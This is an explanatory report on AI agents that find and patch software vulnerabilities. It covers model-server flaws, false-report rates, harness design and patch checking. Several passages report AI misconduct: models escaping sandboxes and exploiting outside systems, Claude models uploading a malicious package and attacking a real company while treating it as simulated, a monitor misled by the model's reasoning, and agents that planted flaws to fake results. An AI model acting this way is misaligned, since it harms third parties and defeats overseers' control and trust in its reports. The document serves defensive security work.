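The remaining argument is that an AI system could exploit flaws in the software that contains it. Developers test agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that containers or virtual machines usually provide, and a flaw in a sandbox can let an agent escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the company's own models hacking out of its systems as a risk, alongside the theft of model weights. It also refers to a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. A patch would not have prevented the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, because somebody had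 misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet.

The escape from OpenAI's sandbox is direct evidence that containment software needs scanning, and Anthropic now has unreleased models try to break out of its virtual machines so that it can repair the weak points. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat and expect defences against states to cover much of the problem. The argument for scanning containment software is the closest to the takeover concern that first motivated the patching plan, but it applies to far less code, mainly the kernel and the software that runs containers and virtual machines. It also makes the risk that a model deliberately leaves out flaws more serious, since the model would be inspecting the software that contains it. A company could reduce that risk by having another developer's model scan the same code.

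### ShadowMQ, a flaw copied between model servers

A large model often doesn't fit on one chip, so a model server divides the work among several processes, sometimes on different machines, that have to exchange messages. Meta's software for its Llama models did this with a messaging library called ZeroMQ and the function `recv_pyobj()`. The function unpacks whatever arrives using pickle, Python's built-in method for turning objects into bytes and back.

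Pickled data can contain instructions that Python runs while unpacking it. This is harmless if the sender is always another part of the same program, but Meta's software accepted messages over the network. Anyone who could reach that connection could send a pickle containing their own commands, and the server would run them before checking whether the message made sense. Programmers call this mistake unsafe deserialisation. A safer design would use a format that holds only data and reject messages from unknown senders.

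Meta fixed the flaw in October 2024. The security firm Oligo then found the same pattern in five other model servers and called it ShadowMQ. The Hacker News reported the following position in 2025:

| Software | CVE | CVSS score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama software | CVE-2024-50050 | 6.3 or 9.3 | Fixed |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | 8.0 | Flaw remains in the old engine; a new engine is the default |
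| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | 8.8 | Fixed |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | None yet | Fixed |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None given | None given | Unpatched |
| SGLang | None given | None given | Incomplete fixes |

In at least a few cases, programmers had copied the code. A note in SGLang's vulnerable file credits vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both. None of these projects had Meta's code as a dependency, so they couldn't get Meta's fix through an ordinary update. Copied code is a general problem for patching, but here it suggests an easy way to improve scanning. After confirming a flaw in one model server, an agent should look for the same pattern in the others.

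It is harder to say how much ShadowMQ endangered the leading AI companies. Oligo's findings mean that an attacker who could reach the connection could take over a machine in the cluster and perhaps steal a model from it. In a well-run cluster, strangers can't reach that connection, so the flaw would help only an intruder who was already inside. The two very different scores for Meta's version may partly reflect disagreement about how easily an attacker could reach the connection. A small firm that has left its model server open to the internet is at greater risk, though it has less worth stealing.

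The coding mistakes in AI software are old ones that have nothing to do with how language models work. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for packages related to language models and found no type of coding weakness unique to them. Code injection was the most common, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. Trend Micro's *Introducing ÆSIR* lists 21 findings from an AI-assisted search of AI software, and at least 12 of them are unsafe deserialisation, often in the code that loads a saved model. A scanner that finds flaws well in ordinary software should therefore do well on AI tools without special preparation.

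### How many flaws AI software has

Published counts of AI-related CVEs are rising quickly, but they differ too much to combine easily. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues from Trend Micro's AI security brand, counts 2,130 for 2025, up 34.6% in a year. The 2025 count is only a little over 1,000 in the company's article on ÆSIR, where the increase is given as 70%, although the article's 2024 figure of just over 450 would mean the count more than doubled.

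The security firm Kaspersky counted 935 flaws in AI and language-model services in the second quarter of 2026, 119 of them critical, according to EngineerIT's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold*. That was about ten times its count for the last quarter of 2025, which must therefore have been below 100. Girnus and colleagues' total, by contrast, averages more than 500 a quarter. The two firms are evidently counting different things, and some of Kaspersky's increase must come from people searching harder.

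Actual attacks are a better guide to present danger. The security firm VulnCheck identified 495 vulnerabilities as newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. According to CyberScoop, almost 6% of them, or fewer than 30, were in AI products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* lists 44 in operating systems and 163 in content management systems, the software behind many ordinary websites. The AI products attacked included tools for building models and for spreading work across machines, the kinds of software AI developers use. They also included agents and gateways, which the developers' customers are more likely to run.

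If only current attacks mattered, website software would come well ahead of AI tools. The case for prioritizing AI tools therefore depends on what a successful attack would be worth, or on how fast attacks are likely to increase. VulnCheck's list is also least likely to include the attacks that matter most here, because a state that had found a way to steal model weights would try to keep it secret.

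### Whether AI developers install fixes sooner

Another argument for putting this software near the front is that AI developers can rebuild their systems quickly, so a fix protects them sooner than it would protect a hospital. OpenAI reports that its security team patched many internal flaws within hours after an early version of Codex Security found them, including a critical one in the checks that keep customers' accounts apart. Anthropic similarly reports that its business customers used its scanning tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to businesses repairing their own code.

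That explanation limits the argument, because the examples show that companies can quickly fix code they control, which is different from updating a dependency. A large AI company could still update a dependency quickly, since its engineers can patch a private copy of an open-source library on the day they find a flaw, before the maintainers have read the report. But the company is then safe even if the maintainers take longer. Its speed is a good reason to tell it about a flaw early, but not to put its dependencies at the front of the maintainers' queue.

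Other users of AI software are often slow to update it. Girnus and colleagues found a significant number of AI servers that were open to the internet, ran outdated software and lacked proper security controls. Most of these servers probably belong to ordinary businesses, universities and hobbyists, so the finding is weak evidence about security at OpenAI or Anthropic, but these users also depend on tools like vLLM.

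Updating quickly helps only if there is a fix and it works. In Wang and colleagues' collection, only 57% of the flaws had a fix, and 8% of those fixes were ineffective. Trend Micro reports that Nvidia patched two flaws in Isaac GR00T, its software for robots, in August 2025. Trend Micro's researchers found ways around both patches, and Nvidia had to issue new ones in November. Users who installed the first patches immediately would still have been exposed for about three more months.

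So the argument holds for a few large developers but not for users of AI software as a group. Before relying on it, programme staff should find out how long a given company takes to update a given package.

### The case against the priority

Critics can fairly suspect self-interest when a company scans its own dependencies and presents this as a public service. The selection rules for the newer programmes are somewhat reassuring. The factors for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for projects that opt in, include exposure to remote attack, number of users and the OpenSSF criticality score. Anthropic doesn't list its own use of a project as a factor. The first 19 projects in OpenAI's Patch the Planet included the Python registry PyPI, the code-signing project Sigstore and the database Valkey, and none of those that Trail of Bits names is a specialised AI tool.

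The companies' other scans are harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell which of the scanned projects each company runs. Publishing a full list would solve this but would also help attackers. A company could instead publish the share of its reviewers' hours that goes to its own dependencies, and how much of that goes to software with few other users. This would reveal little to attackers and let outsiders see whether the public benefits much from the work.

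A stronger objection is that AI developers can pay for this work themselves. In 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it has since fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Few hospitals could do anything similar. A company with these resources doesn't need a charity or government to scan its model servers. But the objection doesn't count against a company spending its own money on software it uses, especially when it shares the fixes. The Atlantic Council argues that AI companies must help protect the open-source ecosystem. Scanning their own dependencies is one way to start, provided they also help maintainers deal with the reports.

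Attacks on hospitals and utilities also do more immediate harm than the theft of an AI model. An attack that closes an emergency department can injure people the same day, while a stolen model would do harm only if someone later used it for something dangerous. Anthropic seems to accept part of this argument, since its Cyber Mission, which began in October, starts with both open-source software and critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and transport (Anthropic, 2026).

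The usual reply is that fixes to open-source code are slow to reach places like hospitals. If 20% of hospitals and 95% of AI developers would install a fix in time to matter, then, all else being equal, an hour spent on AI software would do more good as long as the harm at stake there was more than about a fifth as great as in hospitals. These percentages are invented, and slow updating doesn't make hospitals less important. They may need engineers and replacement equipment more than another upstream patch. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) describes grids and water systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

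Finally, many *attacks need no software flaw*. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribery, extortion, stolen passwords, forgotten backup copies and armed break-ins. Only about seven mainly involve exploiting software flaws, though such flaws could help with several others. The attack on Axios relied on a poisoned package, and Anthropic's incidents in July began with a wrong setting. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that a company's research ideas can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

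A count of methods doesn't show how often attackers use each one, and a real attack usually combines several. An attacker might bribe an employee for a login to the network, then use a flaw in a model server to get access to the weights. Fixing the flaw could stop that attack, but it wouldn't stop an employee who already had permission to copy the weights. A company worried about theft should therefore also limit who has that permission, as Anthropic says it has been doing.

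### Shared foundations and specialised tools

Most of this disagreement disappears for software such as Linux, OpenSSL and Python. AI companies, hospitals and banks all run it, so a good fix helps all of them, and it hardly matters whose interests led to the scan. These projects would rank near the top of a sensible list even if no AI company existed. Prioritizing virtual machine software is nearly as easy to justify, because it contains AI agents and also keeps a hospital's rented cloud server separate from those of other customers.

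The priorities diverge for specialised tools such as vLLM, SGLang and Ray. A hospital gains little from a safer model server unless it, or a company it relies on, uses that server. The case for patching these tools early depends heavily on how bad it would be if someone stole a powerful model or a model escaped. People who think either could lead to mass deaths will want the tools near the front, while people who expect mainly commercial losses will leave them to their owners. CVE counts can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what advanced models could do if they were stolen or escaped.

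The specialised tools have some practical advantages. Many are young and have had little security testing, as Korczynski and Korczynski found in their audit of 25 AI projects, so reviewers may find more flaws per hour than they would in Linux. Some also have maintainers who are ready to act. The vLLM project already uses Codex Security to find and patch flaws as part of its normal work. Sarathi-Serve is a less promising candidate because it was still unpatched a year after Meta fixed the original mistake.

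Public and charitable programmes could reasonably spend their reviewers' time on the shared foundations, including virtual machines, while AI companies pay for the review of specialised tools. Scanning is cheap enough to cover both kinds of software. A company that runs vLLM on the machines that hold its model weights has enough at stake to pay an engineer to check the findings and help the maintainers with the fixes.

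## How an agent finds a flaw and shows that it is real

A model asked to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository will report many that don't exist. It does better inside a harness, a program that gives the model tools, divides its work into small tasks and checks its output. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), from the internet company Cloudflare, explains that an agent working alone pursues only one idea at a time. After about an hour, it has also read more text than fits in its context and starts to forget flaws it has already found. Cloudflare's harness therefore stores every finding in a database and gives each of several hundred agents one narrow question.

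### From a threat model to a crash

The work starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack the software, what they can already do and what they must not be able to do. For Thumbkit, the attacker is a stranger who supplies an image, and the program that loads the library is trusted. The threat model rules out many suspected flaws before anyone investigates them. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* gives the example of a command-line tool built to run the user's scripts. A way to inject an extra command into that tool may be a bug, but it gives attackers no new abilities, since anyone who can use the tool can already run any script.

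An agent can draft a threat model from the code and documentation, but the maintainers know which risks they have already accepted. In *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, the Apache Software Foundation describes scanning 230 of its repositories in three days in August 2026. Beforehand, 75 of its project committees wrote threat models, and the foundation's security team checked each one against the code. Scans that used these threat models cost about a fifth less and produced fewer findings that the projects would have dismissed. A mistaken threat model can also hide a flaw. If Thumbkit's maintainers wrote that every program checks an image's size before calling the library, an agent might dismiss the overflow as the calling program's responsibility.

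Next, the agent ranks the files. In Thumbkit, the code that reads image headers comes first and the list of colour names comes last. Agents may never look at a low-ranked file, so Cloudflare also divides each repository into a grid of code areas and attack types, and sends agents back to the squares that have had little attention.

The agent then forms a hypothesis specific enough to test, such as "A file can declare dimensions whose product doesn't fit in 32 bits, so the loader reserves too little memory." "Look for overflows" would be too vague. To check the hypothesis, the agent traces the width and height from the file to the multiplication and reads every function on the way. Suppose Thumbkit's main loading function rejects images taller than 10,000 pixels, but a second function, which the chat app uses for quick previews, skips that check. The flaw can then be reached only through the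 preview function. Agents can get this step wrong. GitHub found that when a program had several layers of login checks, the model sometimes missed one and reported a flaw that the missed layer would have stopped.

If the agent can't rule out the hypothesis, it tries to reproduce the failure. It builds a copy of Thumbkit with a sanitizer, opens the bad image through the preview function and records the crash. Cloudflare says its results improved most when it gave agents a sandbox where they could crash programs.

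Some serious flaws never cause a crash. GitHub's agent found that one part of the chat server Rocket.Chat started a password check but continued without waiting for the result, so it accepted any password. To confirm this, GitHub's researchers set up a test server and logged in with a wrong password.

A working demonstration doesn't always show a real flaw. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code to make an attack succeed, then reported the flaw they had just created. Others showed only that a function designed to run commands could run them. Cloudflare's harness now requires an agent to name the attacker and the boundary the attack crosses before reporting a flaw. It also runs the proof against an unmodified copy of the code and uses a conventional program, not a model, to check that the files the agent cites exist.

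A second agent then tries to refute the finding. It doesn't see the first agent's notes, so it doesn't start from the reasoning that led to the claim. In Cloudflare's harness, this agent can only try to disprove the finding it is given and can't report flaws of its own. A later stage repeats the check with a different model. Models that learned from much of the same text may make the same mistakes, so this check isn't fully independent, but it is far cheaper than asking a person.

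Several findings can describe one flaw. A crash while Thumbkit copies pixels, another while it converts colours and a written warning about the multiplication all come from the same flaw if correcting the multiplication resolves all three. Cloudflare's pool of 13,841 findings contains about 96 million possible pairs, so ordinary code first picks out findings that share files, functions or unusual words, and an agent checks only those for duplicates.

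Cloudflare's figures show how much these checks remove. Its agents produced 20,799 candidates, and 12,057 survived the first attempt to disprove them. Adding findings from another harness raised the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 findings that were low-risk or in the wrong repository, which left 7,245 for its engineers.

The last step is to rate the flaw's severity. Cloudflare's agent reads the company's configuration and documentation to check whether an attacker on the internet could reach the faulty code. An outside finder usually can't do this, which helps explain why Claude overrated the Temporal flaw. The Apache Software Foundation orders its reports by how people deploy the software, so that volunteers don't spend their free time on severe flaws in code that nobody can reach.

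### How three systems limit false reports

*GitHub's Taskflow Agent* separates suggesting flaws from checking them. In the first stage, the model suggests types of flaw that each part of a program might contain, but is told not to investigate them. A second task starts afresh and treats the suggestions as unverified. For any flaw it reports, it has to give a file, a line number and a realistic attack, and it is told that finding nothing is acceptable.

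GitHub ran this on about 40 repositories, mostly web applications. The model suggested 1,003 possible flaws and judged 139 of them to be real. Removing duplicates left 91, which GitHub's researchers checked by hand. They reported 19, or about one in five, dismissed 52 as too minor and couldn't reproduce the other 20. Those 20 all pointed to actual code, but something else, such as a protection built into web browsers, often prevented the attack. The researchers later added a filter that removed about half of the minor findings, but it also marked a couple of the reported flaws as minor.

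OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a tool that builds a threat model for each repository, examines the code one change at a time, and tries to validate the most promising candidate flaws in an isolated environment before showing them to anyone. This leaves less of the checking to people and gives the project's owner evidence along with the claim. Validation should work best for flaws that a machine can trigger in a copy of the program, and less well for those that depend on how a company has set up its servers.

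Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes the discovery harness used by Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. A person reviews the threat model before the search begins. Agents then find every place where outside data enters the program and collect the permission checks that apply there. Several more agents judge each suspected flaw, with settings that make their reasoning vary, and another agent combines their verdicts. Finally, Mandiant's consultants try to reproduce every confirmed finding and discard any they can't. The harness found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days while Mandiant was investigating a theft of corporate source code.

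Nobody has run the three systems on the same code, so their results don't show which is most accurate. Mandiant's method is probably the safest for a paying client. A programme that scans thousands of repositories can't have a consultant read every threat model, so it needs something closer to OpenAI's automatic validation, with people checking what remains.

### OpenSSL and the Mythos review

The best evidence that agents can find new flaws in well-tested code comes from OpenSSL, the encryption library. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve vulnerabilities, all of which the security company AISLE had found with its AI system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* reports that AISLE started analysing the library in August 2025 and that some of the flaws dated back to 1998. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*,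 quotes AISLE as saying it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that were assigned CVEs in 2025.

OpenSSL's maintainers confirmed all twelve flaws, so the evidence doesn't depend only on AISLE's own claims. The security blog HackingPassion lists one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. Finding them is still impressive, because experts have studied the code for more than 25 years. But a list of accepted flaws leaves out the candidates that AISLE or the maintainers rejected, so it reveals little about how much checking the system needs.

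It is harder to tell how much each new model improves on the last. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range three to thirteen months), a clear gain in exploitation.

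The evidence on discovery is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, but this comparison has the same problem. To separate the model's skill from the effort, someone would have to give both models the same budget on the same code.

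curl offers a harder test, because other AI tools had already examined it. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there, along with four false positives, and that curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies mostly in making fewer false reports and judging severity better. The gain in exploitation helps to explain this, since a model that can make an attack work can also notice when one of its own candidates doesn't.

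### Why success rates differ so much

Anthropic's true positive rate is the share of reviewed candidates that reviewers confirm as real:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{confirmed candidates}}{\text{reviewed candidates}}$$

(Statisticians call this precision, and they usually keep "true positive rate" for the share of existing flaws that a search finds.)

By November 2026, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they had reviewed, or 94.2%. curl confirmed a much smaller share of the reports it received from OSS Scanner, the Anthropic service that sends projects findings nobody has reviewed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 34 published reports on 9 November. curl had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were still waiting. In a later post, *curl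 on OSS-Scanner*, lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg gave the final results for 45 reports: five were vulnerabilities, 36 were "just bugs", three were not bugs at all and one was wrong.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described real defects. The table shows how much the definition of success alone can change a rate.

| Findings | Number judged | Who judged them | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
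| Claude's candidates, all severities, November 2026 | 6,376 | Outside firms | A real flaw, even if already known or unlikely to be fixed | 94.2% |
| Claude's candidates rated high or critical, May 2026 | 1,752 | Mostly outside firms | A real flaw | 90.6% |
| The same 1,752 | 1,752 | Mostly outside firms | A real flaw that is high or critical | 62.4% |
| OSS Scanner's reports to curl | 45 | curl's maintainers | Any real bug | 91% |
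| The same 45 | 45 | curl's maintainers | A vulnerability | 11% |
| Taskflow Agent's findings | 91 | GitHub's researchers | A problem they could reproduce | 78% |
| The same 91 | 91 | GitHub's researchers | A flaw serious enough to report | 21% |

Anthropic and curl's maintainers define a valid finding differently, which explains most of the gap at curl. Anthropic counts a real bug as a true positive even if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because it lies outside the project's threat model. curl's maintainers would call that a bug and reject it as a vulnerability. They had also raised their bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, which must have made such verdicts more common. Outside firms might not have accepted all 36 bugs, but the two sides disagree much more about how to classify the findings than about whether they are real.

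Anthropic's definition also includes flaws that someone had already reported. VulnCheck objects that the rate rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while Anthropic was marking more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and withdrawing 419. A second report of a real flaw is still correct, so the duplicates don't prove that the rate is wrong, but they make it a poor measure of the number of distinct flaws. If an agent reports one real flaw six times and makes four different false reports, its rate is 60% when every report is counted and 20% when each distinct finding is counted once.

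The drop from 90.6% to 62.4% in the May figures occurs because reviewers rated 31% of the real flaws below high severity. The first figure is useful for judging whether the model invents flaws, while a maintainer deciding whether to stop other work for a "critical" report needs the second.

*Selection* matters because the firms have reviewed only 17% of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates, and that sample isn't random, since Anthropic gives priority to those rated high or critical. The share of real flaws among the other 83% could be higher or lower, so it would be a mistake to assume that 94.2% of all the candidates, or about 35,800, are real. Anthropic made a milder version of this assumption in May, when it applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 of its high and critical candidates and projected nearly 3,900 confirmed ones.

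The share of reports that are correct also depends on the codebase. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 functions, recognises 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly reports 1% of the sound ones. In a neglected library with 50 flawed functions, it makes 40 correct reports and about 10 false ones, so roughly 80% of its reports are correct. In a well-tested library with only five flawed functions, the same agent makes four correct reports and about 10 false ones, so fewer than 30% are correct. curl is much more like the well-tested library, so even a good tool is likely to have a low rate there.

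### Flaws the agent misses

None of these rates measures how many flaws an agent misses. An agent that reports only its surest candidate, and is right, has a true positive rate of 100% even if the code contains 49 other flaws. The cautious instructions that reduce false reports can also lead an agent to drop real flaws that it can't prove.

Recall is the share of existing flaws that a search finds. Nobody can calculate it for real software without a complete list of the flaws, so Cloudflare doesn't claim a figure. Repeated runs give some idea of it. One run of an early version of Cloudflare's tool found about half of the flaws that several runs found together, and mostly the simpler ones. GitHub recommends running its agent more than once because a second run can produce entirely different results.

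Mandiant avoids the problem by testing its harness on artificial programs in which its staff have planted flaws. It can then count the flaws the harness misses, and the answers can't have been in the model's training data, as they might have been with a public test. Planted flaws may well be easier to find than those that have survived years of review, so a good score is only weak evidence of how the harness would perform on OpenSSL.

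Two independent searches of the same code can provide a rough estimate. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{flaws found by A} \times \text{flaws found by B}}{\text{flaws found by both}}$$

If one agent finds 20 flaws in Thumbkit, another finds 15 and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. Together the agents have found 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain. The true total is probably higher, because agents tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small.

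OpenSSL shows that even a very successful search leaves flaws behind. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* describes a further release on 7 April 2026 that fixed seven more vulnerabilities. AISLE's system had found five of them, and Anthropic had independently found one of those five.

### How much agents do without help

*SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, a November 2026 survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, tries to put such results on a common scale. It uses levels modeled on those for self-driving cars, based on how much of a task is left to a person.

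| Level | What the system has done on real software |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing |
| A1 | Advised a person, who performed every action |
| A2 | Carried out steps that a person specified |
| A3 | Planned and run the task, though a person prepared each target or helped when it got stuck |
| A4 | Completed the task on a given target without help |
| A5 | Chosen its own targets and worked across many of them for long periods |

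A second scale, from C0 to C3, describes how often the results are correct. At C0 most are wrong, and the level of autonomy doesn't count. At C1 most are right. At C2 they are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if nobody has published an expert's rate. C3 means the same accuracy on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years. The survey measures correctness with true positive rates because people can check every flaw a system reports but can't count the ones it misses.

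By November 2026, agents had reached A4 with expert accuracy in both finding and confirming flaws, including agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In an October test on a company's production code, 94.5% of the reports from a harness using the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro were correct. In early 2024, most systems were at A2, writing fuzz targets and performing other steps that people had laid out.

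Under the survey's rules, having people check the results afterwards doesn't lower the level, so Anthropic's programme counts as A4 even though outside firms review thousands of its candidates. The ratings also depend on how each developer defines a correct result. Mythos Preview's C3 is based on the 90.6% figure, and a stricter definition might have led to a lower rating. Confirmed shares in the survey range from about 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 to 97% at the encryption library wolfSSL.

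The survey's evidence for A5 comes from agents that attacked systems they had not been asked to attack. After OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July 2026, they spent days to weeks finding and exploiting unknown flaws in other organisations' systems.

### Working on an isolated copy

To confirm a flaw, an agent usually has to make an attack work, so it needs a safe place to try one. The best place is a disposable virtual machine that contains a copy of the code and everything it needs to run, with no passwords for real systems and no internet connection. Attacking the photo site's own servers might also confirm the Thumbkit flaw, but it could crash the site or expose its users' pictures.

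In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four incidents in which its models ran without a working barrier. It had reported three of them in July and found the fourth in August. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions wrongly said that the model had no internet access, and they did not state which systems it was allowed to attack.

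In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the Python registry PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later replayed the episode from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real, but the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

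The second case suggests an easy precaution, telling the agent exactly which systems it may touch, but the first shows why that isn't enough. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, though it also wants models to behave well when isolation fails. The harness should enforce the boundary regardless of how the model interprets its surroundings. Monitoring can help, but a monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic found that one such monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Monitors that watch for harmful actions and block them as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour.

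Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Confirming a flaw is closer to the exercises, because the agent is instructed to make an attack succeed. In a simulated version of one exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. An agent that only reads code and writes hypotheses needs less freedom, so a cautious programme could let many agents read code and give only a few a place to run attacks.

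Isolation slows the work because an agent can't download a tool when it needs one. Cloudflare has the agent record what it lacks on a wishlist. A person then decides whether to supply it, and the harness runs the task again. Agents had added to the list 25,472 times across 128 repositories, and one asked for a virtual machine running the FreeBSD operating system to finish confirming a flaw. Cloudflare also found that its sandbox wouldn't start inside a container unless engineers turned off two of the container's protections. A programme that copies this design should run the whole harness inside a separate virtual machine, which adds a barrier if an agent escapes the sandbox.

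## How an agent writes a fix and how the fix is checked

An agent that has confirmed a flaw can start a repair from the input that makes the program fail and the record of where it failed. It looks for the cause, edits the code, compiles it, runs the project's existing tests and replays the failing input. If any step fails, it reads the error message and tries again. Once everything passes, a careful agent looks for variants of the attack before giving the patch to a person.

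Programs often fail in a different part of the code from the mistake. Thumbkit, for example, crashes in the function that copies pixels, but the error is in an earlier multiplication. A fuzzer's crash report lists little more than the functions that were running at the time. The repair agent that Zhang and colleagues built therefore runs the failing input again, records which functions call which, and looks up the types of the variables involved. This extra information raised its success rate by about five percentage points.

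A model can also write a sensible change in a form that the project's tools can't apply. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) tested eight models with one attempt each and no feedback. On average, only 62.5% of their patches could be applied, often because the models reproduced the surrounding lines incorrectly or mixed explanations into the code. Returning the error messages to the models raised the share to 96.1%. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study in which giving agents basic instructions for building and testing C and C++ code raised their success rate by 20 points.

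An agent can look for variants of a flaw by fuzzing the patched program, starting from the original bad input, and by searching the rest of the code for the same mistake. Meta's AutoPatchBench (2025), a benchmark for AI-written patches, includes both fuzzing and differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares their behavior. *PatchBench* (2026), a later benchmark, argues that AutoPatchBench's fuzzing may miss important variants because it is designed to reach as much code as possible instead of concentrating on the flaw.

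### A patch that stops only one file

Suppose the agent repairs Thumbkit by copying the 10,000-pixel height limit from the main loading function into the preview function, which lacks one. Thumbkit now rejects the bad file, which is 16,385 pixels tall. The code compiles, the old tests pass, and the bad file no longer causes a crash.

An attacker then makes a wider, shorter image of 131,072 by 8,193 pixels. It needs 131,072 × 8,193 × 4 = 4,295,491,584 bytes, which wraps round to 524,288, again enough for only one row. Its height is below 10,000, so it passes the new check and overwrites memory as before. It also gets through the main loading function, which the agent had wrongly thought was safe. The patch also stops the chat app from previewing a screenshot of a long conversation, 1,000 pixels wide and 12,000 tall, even though the screenshot needs only 48 million bytes.

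On its second attempt, the agent removes the copied check, does the multiplication with 64-bit numbers and rejects any image that needs more than a billion bytes. This stops both bad files and lets the screenshot through. But if the file format stores width and height as 32-bit numbers, an attacker can declare an image 2,147,483,648 pixels wide and equally tall. That needs 2³¹ × 2³¹ × 4 = 2⁶⁴ bytes, which wraps round to zero in a 64-bit number, and zero is below the limit. A safe version refuses a width of zero and then checks the height by division, before it multiplies the two dimensions:

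$$\text{height} \le \frac{L}{4 \times \text{width}}$$

Here $L$ is the limit of a billion bytes. The three patches look similar, and all of them pass the original tests.

### What recent tests found

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. For the 2025 final, the organisers inserted flaws into real open-source projects. Seven teams' systems, running on isolated networks, searched whole codebases and recent changes for flaws and submitted their own patches. Together, the teams found 54 of the 70 inserted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), according to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

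Team Atlanta, a group of competitors from Georgia Tech, later used flaws from the final to test ordinary coding agents. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), the team combined four agent programs with five models into ten configurations and gave each one 63 crashes from 24 C and Java projects. An agent had up to three attempts at each crash and saw the error output after a failure. To pass, a patch had to compile, satisfy the project's existing tests and stop the original input from crashing the program. The researchers then reviewed all 630 patches by hand to check whether those that passed had fixed the flaw without changing the program's intended behavior.

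The best configuration correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 crashes (71%), compared with 33 for an agent with a 2025 model. But about a fifth of the best configuration's patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. This implies that its patches passed those checks for about 56 crashes, so a benchmark that relied on the checks alone would have scored it at nearly 90%.

Team Atlanta sorted the 145 wrong patches by cause, and some had more than one. The largest group, 55, changed or broke normal behaviour. Another 38 treated the symptom, for example by enlarging a buffer instead of correcting the calculation of its size. In 28, the agent found the right defect but added too weak a check, much like the 64-bit patch for Thumbkit. In others, the agent misjudged what an attacker controls. In Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, many agents still trusted a length that the sender of a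 packet can set to any value.

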